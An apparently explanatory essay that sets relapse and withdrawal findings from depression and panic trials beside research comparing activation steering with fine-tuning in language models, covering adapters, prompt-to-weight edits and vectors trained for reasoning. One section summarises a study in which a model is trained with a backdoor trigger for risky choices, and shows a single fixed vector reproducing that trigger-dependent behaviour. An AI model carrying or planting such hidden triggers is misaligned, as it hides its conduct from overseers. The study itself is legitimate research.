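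They also counted everyone they originally assigned to a treatment, including people who never responded. By this measure, 37.3% of therapy patients got better and stayed well through the follow-up year, compared with 26.9% of those assigned to medication and kept on it, and 16.4% of those switched to placebo. Only the difference between therapy and placebo was significant. Hollon considers this kind of measure safe from the bias because nobody drops out of the comparison. It is a sound way to find out which treatment leaves more people well, but it doesn't show that therapy protected them. In the invented example, 32 of 100 therapy patients and 28 of 100 medication patients would respond and stay well, even though neither treatment has a lasting effect.

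Hollon proposes a trial to settle the question. Researchers would randomly assign patients to cognitive therapy, an antidepressant or a neutral control such as a placebo, treat them until they had fully recovered, then stop all treatment and watch for new episodes for at least a year. Fewer control patients would recover, so the analysis would match them with similar patients in the other groups.

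The control group is needed because a gap in relapse could arise either because therapy lowers the risk or because medication raises it. Hollon suspects that medication raises it. The brain responds to the extra serotonin from an SSRI by making less of its own and becoming less sensitive to it, which may prolong the underlying episode. Hollon cites a meta-analysis of patients who relapsed after recovering and stopping treatment. About 20% relapsed after stopping a placebo, compared with over 40% for SSRIs and up to 75% for an older class of drugs that affects three chemical messengers instead of one. However, people who recover on a placebo may be the ones who would have recovered anyway, so the problem of differing responders applies here too. If Hollon is right, stopping a drug does not restore the original state the way removing a steering vector does.

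### Withdrawal can look like relapse

People who stop an antidepressant can become anxious and low because their bodies have adapted to the drug. A trial that counts these withdrawal symptoms as relapse will make medication's benefits look less durable than they are.

Dolan (2026), in *Emotional distress when stopping antidepressants appears to be due to withdrawal*, reports on research suggesting that a surge of distress during tapering is usually withdrawal, and that physical symptoms such as dizziness help doctors recognize it. By contrast, NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* describes a meta-analysis in which stopping made dizziness, nausea and nervousness more common but was not associated with worsening mood. This suggests that a patient who becomes depressed after stopping is more likely to be relapsing than in withdrawal.

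Some of the physical complaints people report after stopping an antidepressant are not due to the drug. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), about 17% of patients report at least one such symptom after stopping a placebo, and the evidence on long-term antidepressant users is weak.

The speed of withdrawal matters because the brain needs time to readjust. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* recommends tapering most antidepressants over several weeks or months, except fluoxetine, which leaves the body so slowly that it needs no taper. Yet *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication* notes that most trials taper over about two weeks.

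Hollon and colleagues were more careful. They used a longer taper and, in the first month, counted a relapse only after three weeks of symptoms instead of two. This rule would exclude a brief withdrawal reaction but not one that lasted a month, so the 76.2% relapse rate on placebo may be somewhat too high.

### Learning while on a drug

If medication brings relief and therapy brings lasting protection, patients who receive both should do best. In *Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy, Imipramine, or Their Combination for Panic Disorder*, Barlow, Gorman and colleagues (2000) tested this in 312 people with panic disorder, who have sudden attacks of intense fear. In CBT for panic, patients also practice breathing exercises and deliberately bring on the bodily sensations they fear. Imipramine is an older antidepressant.

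Patients had weekly treatment for three months. Those who responded had monthly treatment for six more months, and those who were still responding after that stopped treatment. The table gives the percentage of all patients assigned to each treatment who counted as responders.

| Treatment | After 3 months | After 9 months | 6 months after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT and imipramine | 64% | 56% | 26% |
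| CBT and placebo | 62% | 50% | 41% |
| CBT alone | 54% | 42% | 32% |
| Imipramine alone | 48% | 38% | 20% |
| Placebo alone | 38% | 13% | 13% |

The combination of CBT and imipramine ranked first during treatment. Six months after treatment ended, it ranked below both groups that had received CBT without imipramine.

When all patients were counted, the differences among the three CBT groups at that point were not statistically significant. They were significant among patients who were still responding when treatment stopped. Of these, 52% in the combined group were still well six months later, compared with 82% after CBT alone and 83% after CBT with placebo. So the clearest evidence that imipramine undermined CBT comes from a comparison of responders, which is open to the same objection as before. Barlow and colleagues themselves suggested that the combination may have kept in the trial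 more patients who had needed long-term treatment from the beginning. They found no important differences at the start, but they could not rule out an unmeasured one.

Another hypothesis is state-dependent learning. People and animals sometimes remember a lesson better when they are in the same internal state as when they learned it. A patient on imipramine who brings on a racing heart learns that the feeling is harmless while taking the drug. Without imipramine, the same feeling occurs in a body that is in a different state, and the lesson may not come to mind. (Engineers who steer a model during fine-tuning and then remove the vector have to ask a similar question about what the model learned.)

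The placebo group helps rule out one alternative explanation, that patients who took a pill during therapy gave it the credit for their progress and lost confidence when they stopped. Patients who had CBT with a placebo also had a pill to credit, and they kept their gains. Hollon concludes that the cause was purely pharmacological, which seems a little too firm. Patients on imipramine could have guessed from its side effects that they had the real drug, and given it more credit.

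Barlow and colleagues thought withdrawal played little part, since the relapses were spread over the whole six months. But stopping imipramine may still raise the risk of panic regardless of what the patient has learned, which would be a simpler explanation than state-dependent learning. A trial could distinguish between these explanations by continuing CBT for some patients after they stopped the drug, and comparing them with patients who had the same number of sessions while still taking it.

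Evidence on whether medication interferes with therapy for depression is inconsistent. Voderholzer and colleagues describe a trial in which 15% of patients relapsed within two years after combined treatment, 21% after cognitive therapy alone and 50% after medication alone, so adding medication to therapy did no apparent harm. In another trial they describe, 52% of patients treated with antidepressants, with or without therapy, relapsed, compared with 19% of those treated without antidepressants.

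A larger and more recent trial randomly assigned 452 patients to medication with or without cognitive therapy. Hollon and DeRubeis (2014) found that adding therapy raised the recovery rate, but only in patients whose depression was severe and not chronic. Therapy gave no lasting protection, as about three-quarters of each group had a new episode during a three-year follow-up. Many of the same therapists had worked on the 2005 trial, where therapy without medication did seem to have a lasting effect, so Hollon suspects that the drugs interfered. But the newer trial had no group that received therapy alone, so it can't show that adding medication made the difference.

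### Side effects and effects beyond the target symptom

In the panic trial, 11 of the 83 patients on imipramine alone dropped out in the first three months because of adverse effects, compared with 2 of the 65 who took imipramine with CBT. Both groups reported taking similar doses. These numbers are small, but CBT for panic teaches people to be less afraid of bodily sensations, so it may have made the drug's side effects easier to tolerate.

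Antidepressants affect more than mood. Voderholzer and colleagues list weight gain, sweating, loss of libido and other sexual problems in people who take SSRIs or related drugs for several years. Some patients also report emotional blunting, in which they feel all emotions less strongly, including pleasant ones.

Therapy can also do harm. Patients may develop new symptoms, get worse or become dependent on the therapist, and their family and working relationships may suffer. Voderholzer and colleagues estimate that 5% to 20% of patients experience some unwanted event, and say researchers often fail to report such events. They cite a study in which drug trials were 9 to 20 times as likely as therapy trials to report adverse events.

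That ratio reflects differences in record-keeping more than differences in safety. In the panic trial, a psychiatrist monitored adverse effects in regular sessions with every patient who took a pill, but not with patients who had CBT alone. No one in the CBT-alone group is recorded as leaving because of adverse effects, but this is weak evidence that the therapy did no harm.

Counts of adverse events can also reflect how ill patients remain. In the 452-patient trial, Hollon and DeRubeis recorded 49 serious adverse events with therapy and medication together and 71 with medication alone. The difference was largely because patients who also had therapy spent less time depressed. Voderholzer and colleagues found no data on whether stopping therapy causes symptoms of its own, as stopping an antidepressant can.

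## Benchmark tasks where an activation shift replaces a weight update

Experiments on language models can vary where a change is made while keeping the method that produces it the same. A psychiatric trial comparing therapy with medication can't do this, because the two differ both in where they first act and in how they produce their effects. An engineer can freeze all of a model's original weights and train a change to its activations, using the same examples and the same gradient descent as fine-tuning. If this model and the fine-tuned one score equally, the location of the change made little difference. We learn nothing from this about directions found by comparing activations, because both changes came from training.

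### Matching terms in a gated MLP

Most current models use a gated version of the MLP. It multiplies the incoming vector $h$ by two matrices, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to one of the results, and multiplies the two results entry by entry (written $\odot$). A third matrix, the down-projection $W_d$, then turns the product $m$ into a vector that fits the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h)\odot W_u h$$

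In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues work out how this output changes if $h$ moves slightly, and how it changes if the weights move slightly. Both answers are first-order approximations, meaning that they ignore products of two small changes. With $g = \phi'(W_g h)\odot W_u h$ as shorthand, they are:

$$\text{steering:}\quad W_d\big[\,g\odot(W_g\,\Delta h) + \phi(W_g h)\odot(W_u\,\Delta h)\,\big]$$

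$$\text{fine-tuning:}\quad W_d\big[\,g\odot(\Delta W_g\,h) + \phi(W_g h)\odot(\Delta W_u\,h)\,\big] + \Delta W_d\,m$$

The terms in brackets match if $W_g\,\Delta h = \Delta W_g\,h$ and $W_u\,\Delta h = \Delta W_u\,h$. Suppose each quantity is a single number, with $W_g = 1$, $W_u = 3$ and $h = 2$. Raising $W_g$ by 0.05 and $W_u$ by 0.15 has the same effect as raising $h$ by 0.1. But at $h = 4$, the same weight changes are equivalent to raising $h$ by 0.2. So a fixed steering vector usually can't replace a weight update exactly, because the required change in $h$ varies with the input.

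The final term, $\Delta W_d\,m$, has no counterpart when steering acts before the MLP. Fine-tuning can change the down-projection so that it writes features the MLP already computes in a new direction, whereas steering the input only changes which features the MLP computes.

In *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, a blog post on the same work, Adila and Cooper conclude that matching the full update from this position is very hard, if not impossible. "Impossible" seems too strong for any single token, because $W_d$ usually has many more columns than rows. Its output can therefore point in any direction, and some change to $h$ will often produce the required output. But each token would need a different change, and some of those changes might be too large for the approximation to hold.

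### Steering after the whole block

Steering the MLP's output avoids this problem, because a vector added there can in principle equal any change that fine-tuning makes to that output. However, a copy of the stream bypasses the MLP, carrying what attention has added, and fine-tuning may have changed that too.

This matters for adapters, which are small trained functions that take an activation as input and compute what to add to it. An adapter at the MLP's output doesn't receive the copy of the activation that bypasses the MLP, while an adapter after the block receives the sum of that copy and the MLP's output.

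In a Llama model tested on Winogrande, a set of sentence-completion puzzles, the MLP's output was 40% to 70% as large as the whole block's output, depending on the layer. Adila, Cooper and colleagues treat this as a limit on how much of fine-tuning's effect steering at the MLP can reproduce. This inference is loose because the size of an output doesn't measure how much fine-tuning changed it.

In a standard block, adding a fixed vector $v$ to the MLP's output has the same effect as adding it after the block, because the block simply sums the MLP's output and the stream. The position matters only when the addition depends on what the adapter reads. In the extreme case where $W_d$ is zero, an adapter at the MLP's output always reads zeros and can only add a constant, while an adapter after the block can still vary what it adds with the text. However, an adapter after the block can't always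 copy what an adapter at the MLP could do, because it may be unable to distinguish the MLP's output from the stream once the model has summed them.

### An example with one number

A block that computes $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ shows how fine-tuning and steering can differ. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the block outputs $1 + 1 = 2$ at $x = 1$ and $-1 + 0 = -1$ at $x = -1$.

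Suppose fine-tuning can only rescale $F$, and linear steering can only rescale the sum. The table adds a fixed vector for comparison.

| Change | Output at $x=1$ | Output at $x=-1$ | Can it reach 3 and −1? | Can it reach 4 and −2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: $x + \alpha F(x)$ | $1+\alpha$ | $-1$ | Yes, $\alpha = 2$ | No |
| Linear steering: $\beta\,(x + F(x))$ | $2\beta$ | $-\beta$ | No | Yes, $\beta = 2$ |
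| Fixed vector: $x + F(x) + v$ | $2+v$ | $-1+v$ | No | No |
| Both rescalings: $\beta\,(x + \alpha F(x))$ | $\beta(1+\alpha)$ | $-\beta$ | Yes | Yes |

Fine-tuning can't change the output at $x = -1$, because $F$ is zero there and fine-tuning doesn't affect the copy of $x$ that bypasses $F$. Steering multiplies both outputs by the same factor, because it acts on the sum of $x$ and $F(x)$.

The restriction on fine-tuning is somewhat artificial, because real MLPs have thousands of units. If the block had even a second unit computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, fine-tuning could reach 4 and −2 by adding three times the first unit and subtracting the second. The example proves that the two methods can express different functions, but we need experiments to find out whether the difference matters in practice.

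### Accuracy on six tasks

Adila, Cooper and colleagues trained a rank-8 linear adapter of the form $h \to h + W_2 W_1 h$ after every block. They compared it with full fine-tuning and LoRA on four models, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The six tasks were BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), Winogrande, ARC Challenge (school science questions), GSM8K and AQuA (both mathematical word problems), and ListOps (nested calculations on long lists).

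Averaged over the tasks, the adapter's accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with only about 0.04% as many trained parameters. LoRA averaged 2.2 points below full fine-tuning on the small Llama model and 1.7 below on Gemma. Its shortfall on Gemma came entirely from ListOps, where it lost 12.2 points. On Qwen, LoRA was 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and the adapter was 0.9 below. So the adapter roughly matches LoRA's accuracy with about a tenth as many trained parameters, but it isn't consistently better.

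Some of the matches mean little. After full fine-tuning, Gemma answered 51.4% of the Winogrande questions correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Any method that also failed to learn the task would therefore count as a match. The main comparison also leaves out the models' accuracy before training, so we can't calculate what share of the improvement each method achieved.

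A single fixed vector after each block did somewhat worse than the adapter, averaging 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. On Qwen, more than half of the gap came from ListOps, where the vectors fell 11.8 points short.

ReFT (representation fine-tuning), an earlier kind of trained activation adapter, averaged 2.8 to 10.9 points below full fine-tuning. It changes a vector $y$ to

$$y + R^\top(Wy + b - Ry)$$

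where $R$ picks out a few directions and training sets $R$, $W$ and $b$. If $y$ is the MLP's output $W_d m$, this amounts to changing the down-projection within those few directions and adding a constant, as Adila and Cooper point out. They attribute ReFT's lower scores to its position before the two paths rejoin. However, the blog post places ReFT at the MLP's output and the paper places it in the residual stream. ReFT also requires the rows of $R$ to be at right angles to one another, which their own adapter does not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

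The adapter also worked with two other kinds of training. After instruction tuning on about 52,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B with the linear adapter won 11.0% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 11.5% for full fine-tuning and 10.5% for the better LoRA. The standard errors are about half a point, so these scores are hard to tell apart.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Training a small reasoning model this way on GSM8K raised its score from 10.2% to 84.3% with the linear adapter and to 81.5% with LoRA. The starting score is surprisingly low for a model already trained to reason, so part of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form. The comparison did not include full fine-tuning.

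All of these tests measured performance on the trained task. Adila, Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study broader side effects or what happens when the inputs change, so equal accuracy doesn't show whether the two methods affect the model equally beyond that task.

### Training weights and activations together

When Adila, Cooper and colleagues trained LoRA and an adapter together, the combination often did no better than the stronger of the two alone, even though training both should help if fine-tuning and steering can express different functions.

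They trace this to the start of training, when both additions are close to zero. Gradient descent pushes each one toward the outputs that would most reduce the remaining error, and both are responding to the same error. For a simplified block, the first updates are approximately proportional to

$$\delta h \propto R\,Y^\top, \qquad \delta W \propto R\,F^\top$$

Here $\delta h$ is the adapter's matrix, $\delta W$ is the weight update, $R$ is now the matrix of remaining errors, $Y$ holds the block's outputs and $F$ holds the MLP's features. The two updates can therefore write in very similar directions. In a Llama model trained on Winogrande, their leading 50 directions were closely aligned at all three layers examined.

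To keep the adapter and LoRA separate, the researchers used projection to remove from the adapter's output any part in the directions that LoRA writes to. This raised the joint score in seven of nine combinations of model and task. On GSM8K, for example, Gemma went from 22.8% to 24.4%, compared with 23.8% for a larger LoRA alone. But the constrained pair beat both LoRA alone and the adapter alone in only four of the nine cases, usually by less than a point.

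A weight change and an activation change trained side by side in one model drifted into the same subspace. This is some of the best evidence in this work that the two kinds of change can have the same internal effect. Comparing the internal shifts of two separately trained models would be a more direct test.

### Turning a trained weight update into vectors

The first-order comparison suggests that we can train a LoRA and then calculate vectors that should have the same effect. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) tried this in *First-Order Steering*. They measured how a layer's output begins to change as the LoRA update is increased from zero, then averaged that change over many prompts to get a fixed vector.

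One experiment used three trained LoRAs, which made a model use elaborate analogies, answer in bullet points or write in archaic language. The behaviors were tested alone and in combination, and classifiers judged whether each requested behavior appeared.

| Model | LoRA updates in the weights | Calculated vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 89.4% | 76.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 32.6% |
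| Gemma 4 E2B | 68.5% | 33.7% |

The conversion nearly worked on Qwen but lost at least half the effect on the other two models. On those two models, the vectors produced analogies 0.3% of the time, compared with 77.5% and 62.3% for the LoRA updates. The loss could arise because the method ignores higher-order effects and uses the average of a change that varies with the prompt. The calculated vectors still beat difference-in-means steering when both acted at a single layer (42.6% against 27.4%, averaged over the models).

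So the first-order equivalence probably isn't the main reason trained adapters match fine-tuning. An experiment by Adila and Cooper also suggests this. They recorded how fine-tuning shifted a model's activations, then fitted a linear function to predict this shift from the original activations. Steering with that function often produced output probabilities further from the fine-tuned model's than ReFT's were. Yet linear adapters trained directly on the tasks reached nearly the same accuracy as fine-tuning. These adapters may have learned different internal changes that solve the tasks about as well.

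### A fixed vector is a change of bias

A fixed steering vector acts as a bias, so training steering vectors is the same as training biases and freezing everything else. In a model without biases, the vector can't be absorbed into an existing matrix such as the down-projection, because no change $\Delta W_d$ satisfies $\Delta W_d\,m = v$ for every $m$ when $v$ is nonzero.

No matrix can do that, because doubling $m$ doubles the result. Suppose $m$ has two entries and both columns of $\Delta W_d$ equal $v$. The matrix then adds $v$ when $m$ is (1, 0) or (0, 1), as intended. But it adds $2v$ when $m$ is (1, 1), and nothing when $m$ is (0, 0). (Projection is different. It is itself a matrix multiplication, so engineers can fold it into the weights exactly.)

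The same difficulty arises with a rank-1 LoRA. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

### Prompts written into weights

The same problem comes up in research that turns prompts into weight changes. Telling a model to translate a word changes its activations, and a suitable weight change can have the same effect without the instruction. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, give an exact formula. Let $z$ be the input to the MLP without the prompt and $z_C$ the input with it. For each of the MLP's first two matrices, they set

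$$\Delta W = \frac{W(z_C - z)\,z^\top}{\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying by $z$ gives $(W + \Delta W)z = Wz_C$, so the MLP computes what it would have computed with the prompt. The part of the prompt's effect that bypasses the MLP would normally go into a bias. Gemma and Llama models have no bias there, so for Gemma the researchers instead adjust a scaling step at the end of the block. Repeating this layer by layer reproduces the whole prompted model. On Gemma 3, the altered model without the prompt gave almost the same probabilities as the original model with it.

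But the formula contains $z$, so each weight change applies to a single token. Goldwaser and colleagues recalculated the weights before every new token. They proved that a weight change can replace a prompt for a given token, which is a weaker result than finding one lasting change that replaces it for all inputs.

In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) looked for a lasting change to the model that could replace an instruction in the prompt. They ran Gemma 3 1B on sample inputs with and without an instruction and calculated the single set of changes that best accounted for the differences in activations. The fixed vector with the smallest squared error is the average of those differences. The difference-in-means recipe computes this same average, so the result gives a justification for it. Gemma's MLP has no output bias to hold the vector, so they approximated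 its effect by changing the down-projection weights, using the activations in their sample.

Unlike the trained adapters, this method calculates its weight edit from activations, without gradient descent. It worked well for simple instructions. With 10 examples, the edited model added or multiplied three single-digit numbers perfectly without being told which to do. After it rewrote toxic sentences, 6.2% remained toxic, compared with 6.7% for the prompted model, but its versions kept less of the original meaning. It did much worse than the prompted model at naming capitals and countries, getting 47.6% correct compared with 79.0%.

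The edits' success also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Mazzawi and colleagues wrote an invented dictionary of 32 entries into the weights, and the model recalled 91% of them when asked in the phrasing used to calculate the edit, but 42.7% when asked in different phrasing. Tested only with the original phrasing, the edit would have seemed nearly equivalent to the prompt.

### Reasoning trained through steering vectors

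In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on math problems to train one vector per layer, with all the original weights frozen. Mathematical reasoning seems a hard case for fixed vectors, because each problem needs different steps. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward only if it had the correct answer inside a required marker. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

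| Model | Before training | All weights | LoRA | Vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6% | 78.9% | 76.5% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 29.3% | 86.5% | 85.4% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 76.5% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

On MATH, a harder set of problems, the vectors trailed full training by 1.6 to 5.3 points on three models and beat it by 6.9 on Qwen2.5 1.5B. LoRA beat full training by even more on that model, so the full training run may have gone badly. The researchers tried only a narrow range of training settings.

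Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens reasoning skills the model already has. This conclusion depends on an assumption they don't test, that a fixed vector can amplify existing features but can't create new ones. The scores before training also make the models seem to have learned more about mathematics than they did, because a model that solved a problem but left out the required marker got no credit.

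In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up on what such vectors do, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used six harder mathematics benchmarks. With vectors at every layer, Qwen2.5-Math 7B averaged 42.9%, compared with 43.8% after full training, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 25.8%, compared with 26.4%.

Some of this gain has little to do with better reasoning. The untrained Qwen model scored 14.3% when it chose each token at random according to its probabilities, as in the main tests, and 24.8% when it always took the most probable token. Training may therefore have helped partly by making unlikely tokens rarer.

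A vector at Qwen's last layer alone closed more than half the gap between the untrained and fully trained models, and it mainly made answers begin with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about three-quarters of that vector's gain. The vector at the layer before favored words about procedure, along with line breaks and the symbols that begin comments in code.

Vectors trained at different layers could produce similar accuracy without being versions of the same vector. By the time the effect of an early vector reached later layers, it was nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained there. Sinii and colleagues did not compare any of these shifts with the internal shift of the fully trained model. For reasoning, we therefore have good evidence that activation shifts and weight updates reach similar accuracy, but not that they change the model internally in the same way.

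Very small weight changes can work too, so the small size of these changes is not unique to activation steering. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a LoRA with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model, trained on 100 problems to imitate a model that had gone through reinforcement learning, matched that model's accuracy. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes a version of LoRA that can shrink to a single trained parameter. However, according to *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), training a random selection of a LoRA's parameters is enough for ordinary fine-tuning of base models but fails under reinforcement learning.

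### Averaging a trained model's shift

The image and video experiments by Meral and colleagues come closest to separating the location of a change from its source. They used diffusion transformers, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture emerges. Other developers had already used reinforcement learning to improve these models at tasks such as writing legible text in an image. Meral and colleagues tried to reproduce those improvements by adding vectors to the blocks of the original model. The vectors differed between early and late steps but were the same for every prompt.

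The researchers obtained some vectors by averaging the difference between the trained and original models' activations, and others by using gradient descent to make the steered model's output match the trained model's. Across six image models, the averaged vectors recovered between 12% and 79% of the improvement in score, while the fitted vectors recovered 90% to 96%. Both were fixed vectors at the same places in the same frozen model, so the difference in recovery came from how the researchers found them. This agrees with the comparison by Gröger and colleagues on language models, although their averages came from contrasting texts rather than from two models.

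For legible text, the averaged vectors recovered 21.5% of the gain and the fitted vectors recovered 94.4%. The fitted vectors kept 96% of their effect after the researchers removed their component along the averaged direction. The average internal shift therefore poorly predicted which direction would reproduce the behavior.

In other respects, the steered and trained models were very similar. When Meral and colleagues blocked the changes in what the image part of the network receives from the text part, the steered model kept 20.5% of its gain in legible text and the trained model kept 26.4%, so both gains depended mainly on those changes. Their side effects also matched. Training the model to produce images that people prefer removed nearly half of the variety among its images for the same prompt, and the fitted vectors caused almost exactly the same loss.

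Fitted vectors matched ordinary fine-tuning less closely when the fine-tuning had trained a model to draw a person absent from its earlier training data. For six fictional people, the vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA with the same number of trained values recovered more. A fixed vector seems to work best when the frozen model can already produce what the training rewards.

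## Fine-tuning that turns out to learn a steering vector

Training a steering vector limits the change to a fixed vector, whereas what LoRA adds can vary with every token. Yet Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found several tasks on which LoRA learned something close to a fixed vector, as they report in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*.

### Learning what the examples never state

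In out-of-context reasoning, a fine-tuned model uses information that its training examples imply but never state, and that the prompt doesn't contain either. Wang and colleagues took four tasks from earlier research:

- Risky or safe choices: the model learns to pick the riskier option (or always the safer one) in many invented scenarios, with no labels saying which is which. The test asks whether it tends to take risks.
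- Hidden cities: the examples give distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and other cities. The test asks for the city's real name and for other facts about it.
- Unnamed functions: the examples give inputs and outputs of a Python function with a random six-letter name, such as one that computes $3x + 2$. The test asks for a description in words or code.
- Backdoor: the model learns to choose riskily when the prompt contains a trigger and safely otherwise. The test asks whether it has such a trigger.

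The researchers trained rank-64 LoRAs on the MLPs of Gemma 3 12B. One version changed every layer, and the other changed only the down-projection of a single layer, which makes the change easier to study because it enters the residual stream at one place. For the single-layer version, the best layer was 22 for risky choices, 15 for the city of Tokyo and 2 for the function $3x + 2$.

Outside the backdoor task, where every method did badly on the test, the single-layer LoRA did at least as well as the all-layer one. On cities and functions, the all-layer LoRA failed the tests almost completely, probably because it overfitted, and so didn't produce the behavior that Wang and colleagues wanted to explain. They went on to examine the single-layer adapters, which are a little unusual because people usually apply LoRA to many layers.

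### Sixty-four directions available, one used

A rank-1 LoRA amounts to a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a higher-rank LoRA as a sum of several such vectors, so the rank-64 adapter could combine 64 of them in different proportions at each token.

Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors that LoRA added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. On risky choices, cities and functions, the absolute value of the cosine was close to 1 for almost all of the 780 pairs of these vectors. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) calculates that two random directions in spaces of about this size have a cosine of 0, give or take 0.02.

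So the adapter wrote along a single direction, even on text about naval history. This doesn't show that it added a fixed vector, because absolute cosines ignore length and sign. The rank-1 LoRA in the earlier two-number example also wrote along one direction, but by a different amount on each input.

The researchers therefore extracted a vector from the LoRA and tested it on its own. They either scaled the additions to length one and averaged them, or took their first principal component, the direction along which they varied most. In both cases, they set the vector's length to the average amount that LoRA had added along that direction. On the function task, the extracted vectors worked in early layers but less reliably than LoRA.

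The direction extracted for risky choices was partly readable. Multiplying it by the matrix that turns activations into token scores shows which words it makes more likely. For a model trained to choose safely, these included "lowering", "cautious", and Chinese and Russian words for reduction. The same procedure gave no meaningful words for the Tokyo direction.

Finally, Wang and colleagues trained a vector from scratch without LoRA, keeping every weight frozen. Outside the backdoor task, the vector matched or beat LoRA on the tests. But on the cities and functions tasks, they chose to add the vector only at the codename's tokens, whereas LoRA had to learn where to act or do without that restriction.

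They suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk-taking or a particular city, and that many of its circuits use these representations. Both kinds of training find a vector that moves the activations toward the right concept. This improves performance on the training task and also changes the answers to other questions that depend on the concept.

### Different directions, similar behavior

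If training makes "City 12345" stand for London, the obvious vector for it to learn is the average activation for "London" minus the activation for the codename. Adding this difference vector in early layers does work. But the vectors learned for functions had very low cosine similarity with the corresponding difference vectors, no higher than with the difference vectors for other functions. Five training runs on the same function with different random seeds also produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

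These results seem to conflict with the idea that training finds a single direction for each concept. Several directions can have the same effect if later layers respond to only some features of the activation. For example, if a later layer's output depends only on the sum of two numbers in the activation, adding (2, 0) or (0, 2) to them has the same effect because both raise the sum by 2, even though the two vectors are at right angles.

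Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general version. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's output scores begin to change as an activation moves. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, the scores $o$ are approximately

$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v$$

If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. All such $v_0$ make up the null space of $J$, and if it contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect. However, $J$ changes with the prompt, so a component that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

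Their experiments support a weaker conclusion. They steered two models toward traits such as formality and politeness, then added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector. Automatic ratings of the traits hardly changed. But the random vectors had length 1, so this test was easy to pass if the steering vector was much longer.

In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added vectors as long as the steering vector and measured how far they moved the model's raw scores for the next token. The added vectors moved those scores 85% to 105% as far as steering did in Qwen and 54% to 84% as far in Llama, so the models were clearly responding to these directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath still count this as equivalence, because replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores further. But a random replacement of the same length usually changes the steering vector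 about 1.4 times as much as the added vectors do, so we would expect it to have a larger effect. Their results show that different vectors can produce similar trait ratings, which is a much weaker finding than that they produce the same output.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) provides better evidence for a shared mechanism. It found that three kinds of refusal vector acted through circuits that overlapped by roughly 90%, even though the vectors' pairwise cosines were only 0.10 to 0.42. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a vector chosen at layer 3 worked on one of the other question sets, although it aligned with none of the vectors for those sets.

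The training procedure may also explain some of the variation between seeds. Wang and colleagues started each vector in a random direction with length 1 and trained it without weight decay, which would have pulled unneeded values toward zero. Any component that had no effect on the training loss would therefore have kept its random starting value. These values could account for much of the difference between runs if the finished vectors were not much longer than 1.

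A low cosine similarity between two vectors is therefore weak evidence that they work differently. This also holds when comparing a steering vector with the internal shift from fine-tuning, so it helps to check whether their effects converge in later layers before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

### How a constant vector can act conditionally

In the backdoor task, the model must make risky choices only when a trigger is present. Wang and colleagues trained a single vector for this task and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the kind used in training. This is surprising because a fixed vector seems unable to produce behavior that depends on the prompt.

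Attention offers a possible explanation. The last token has a query vector $q$, and each token $j$ that it can read from has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector. The model scores each token by how well its key matches the query, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and brings in the values in those proportions. *Don't Lose Focus* works out what happens when someone adds a constant vector $r$ to the query:

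$$\frac{(q + r)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector. The added term depends on the key, so the same $r$ can raise one token's score and leave another's unchanged. If the term raised every score equally, the attention weights wouldn't change.

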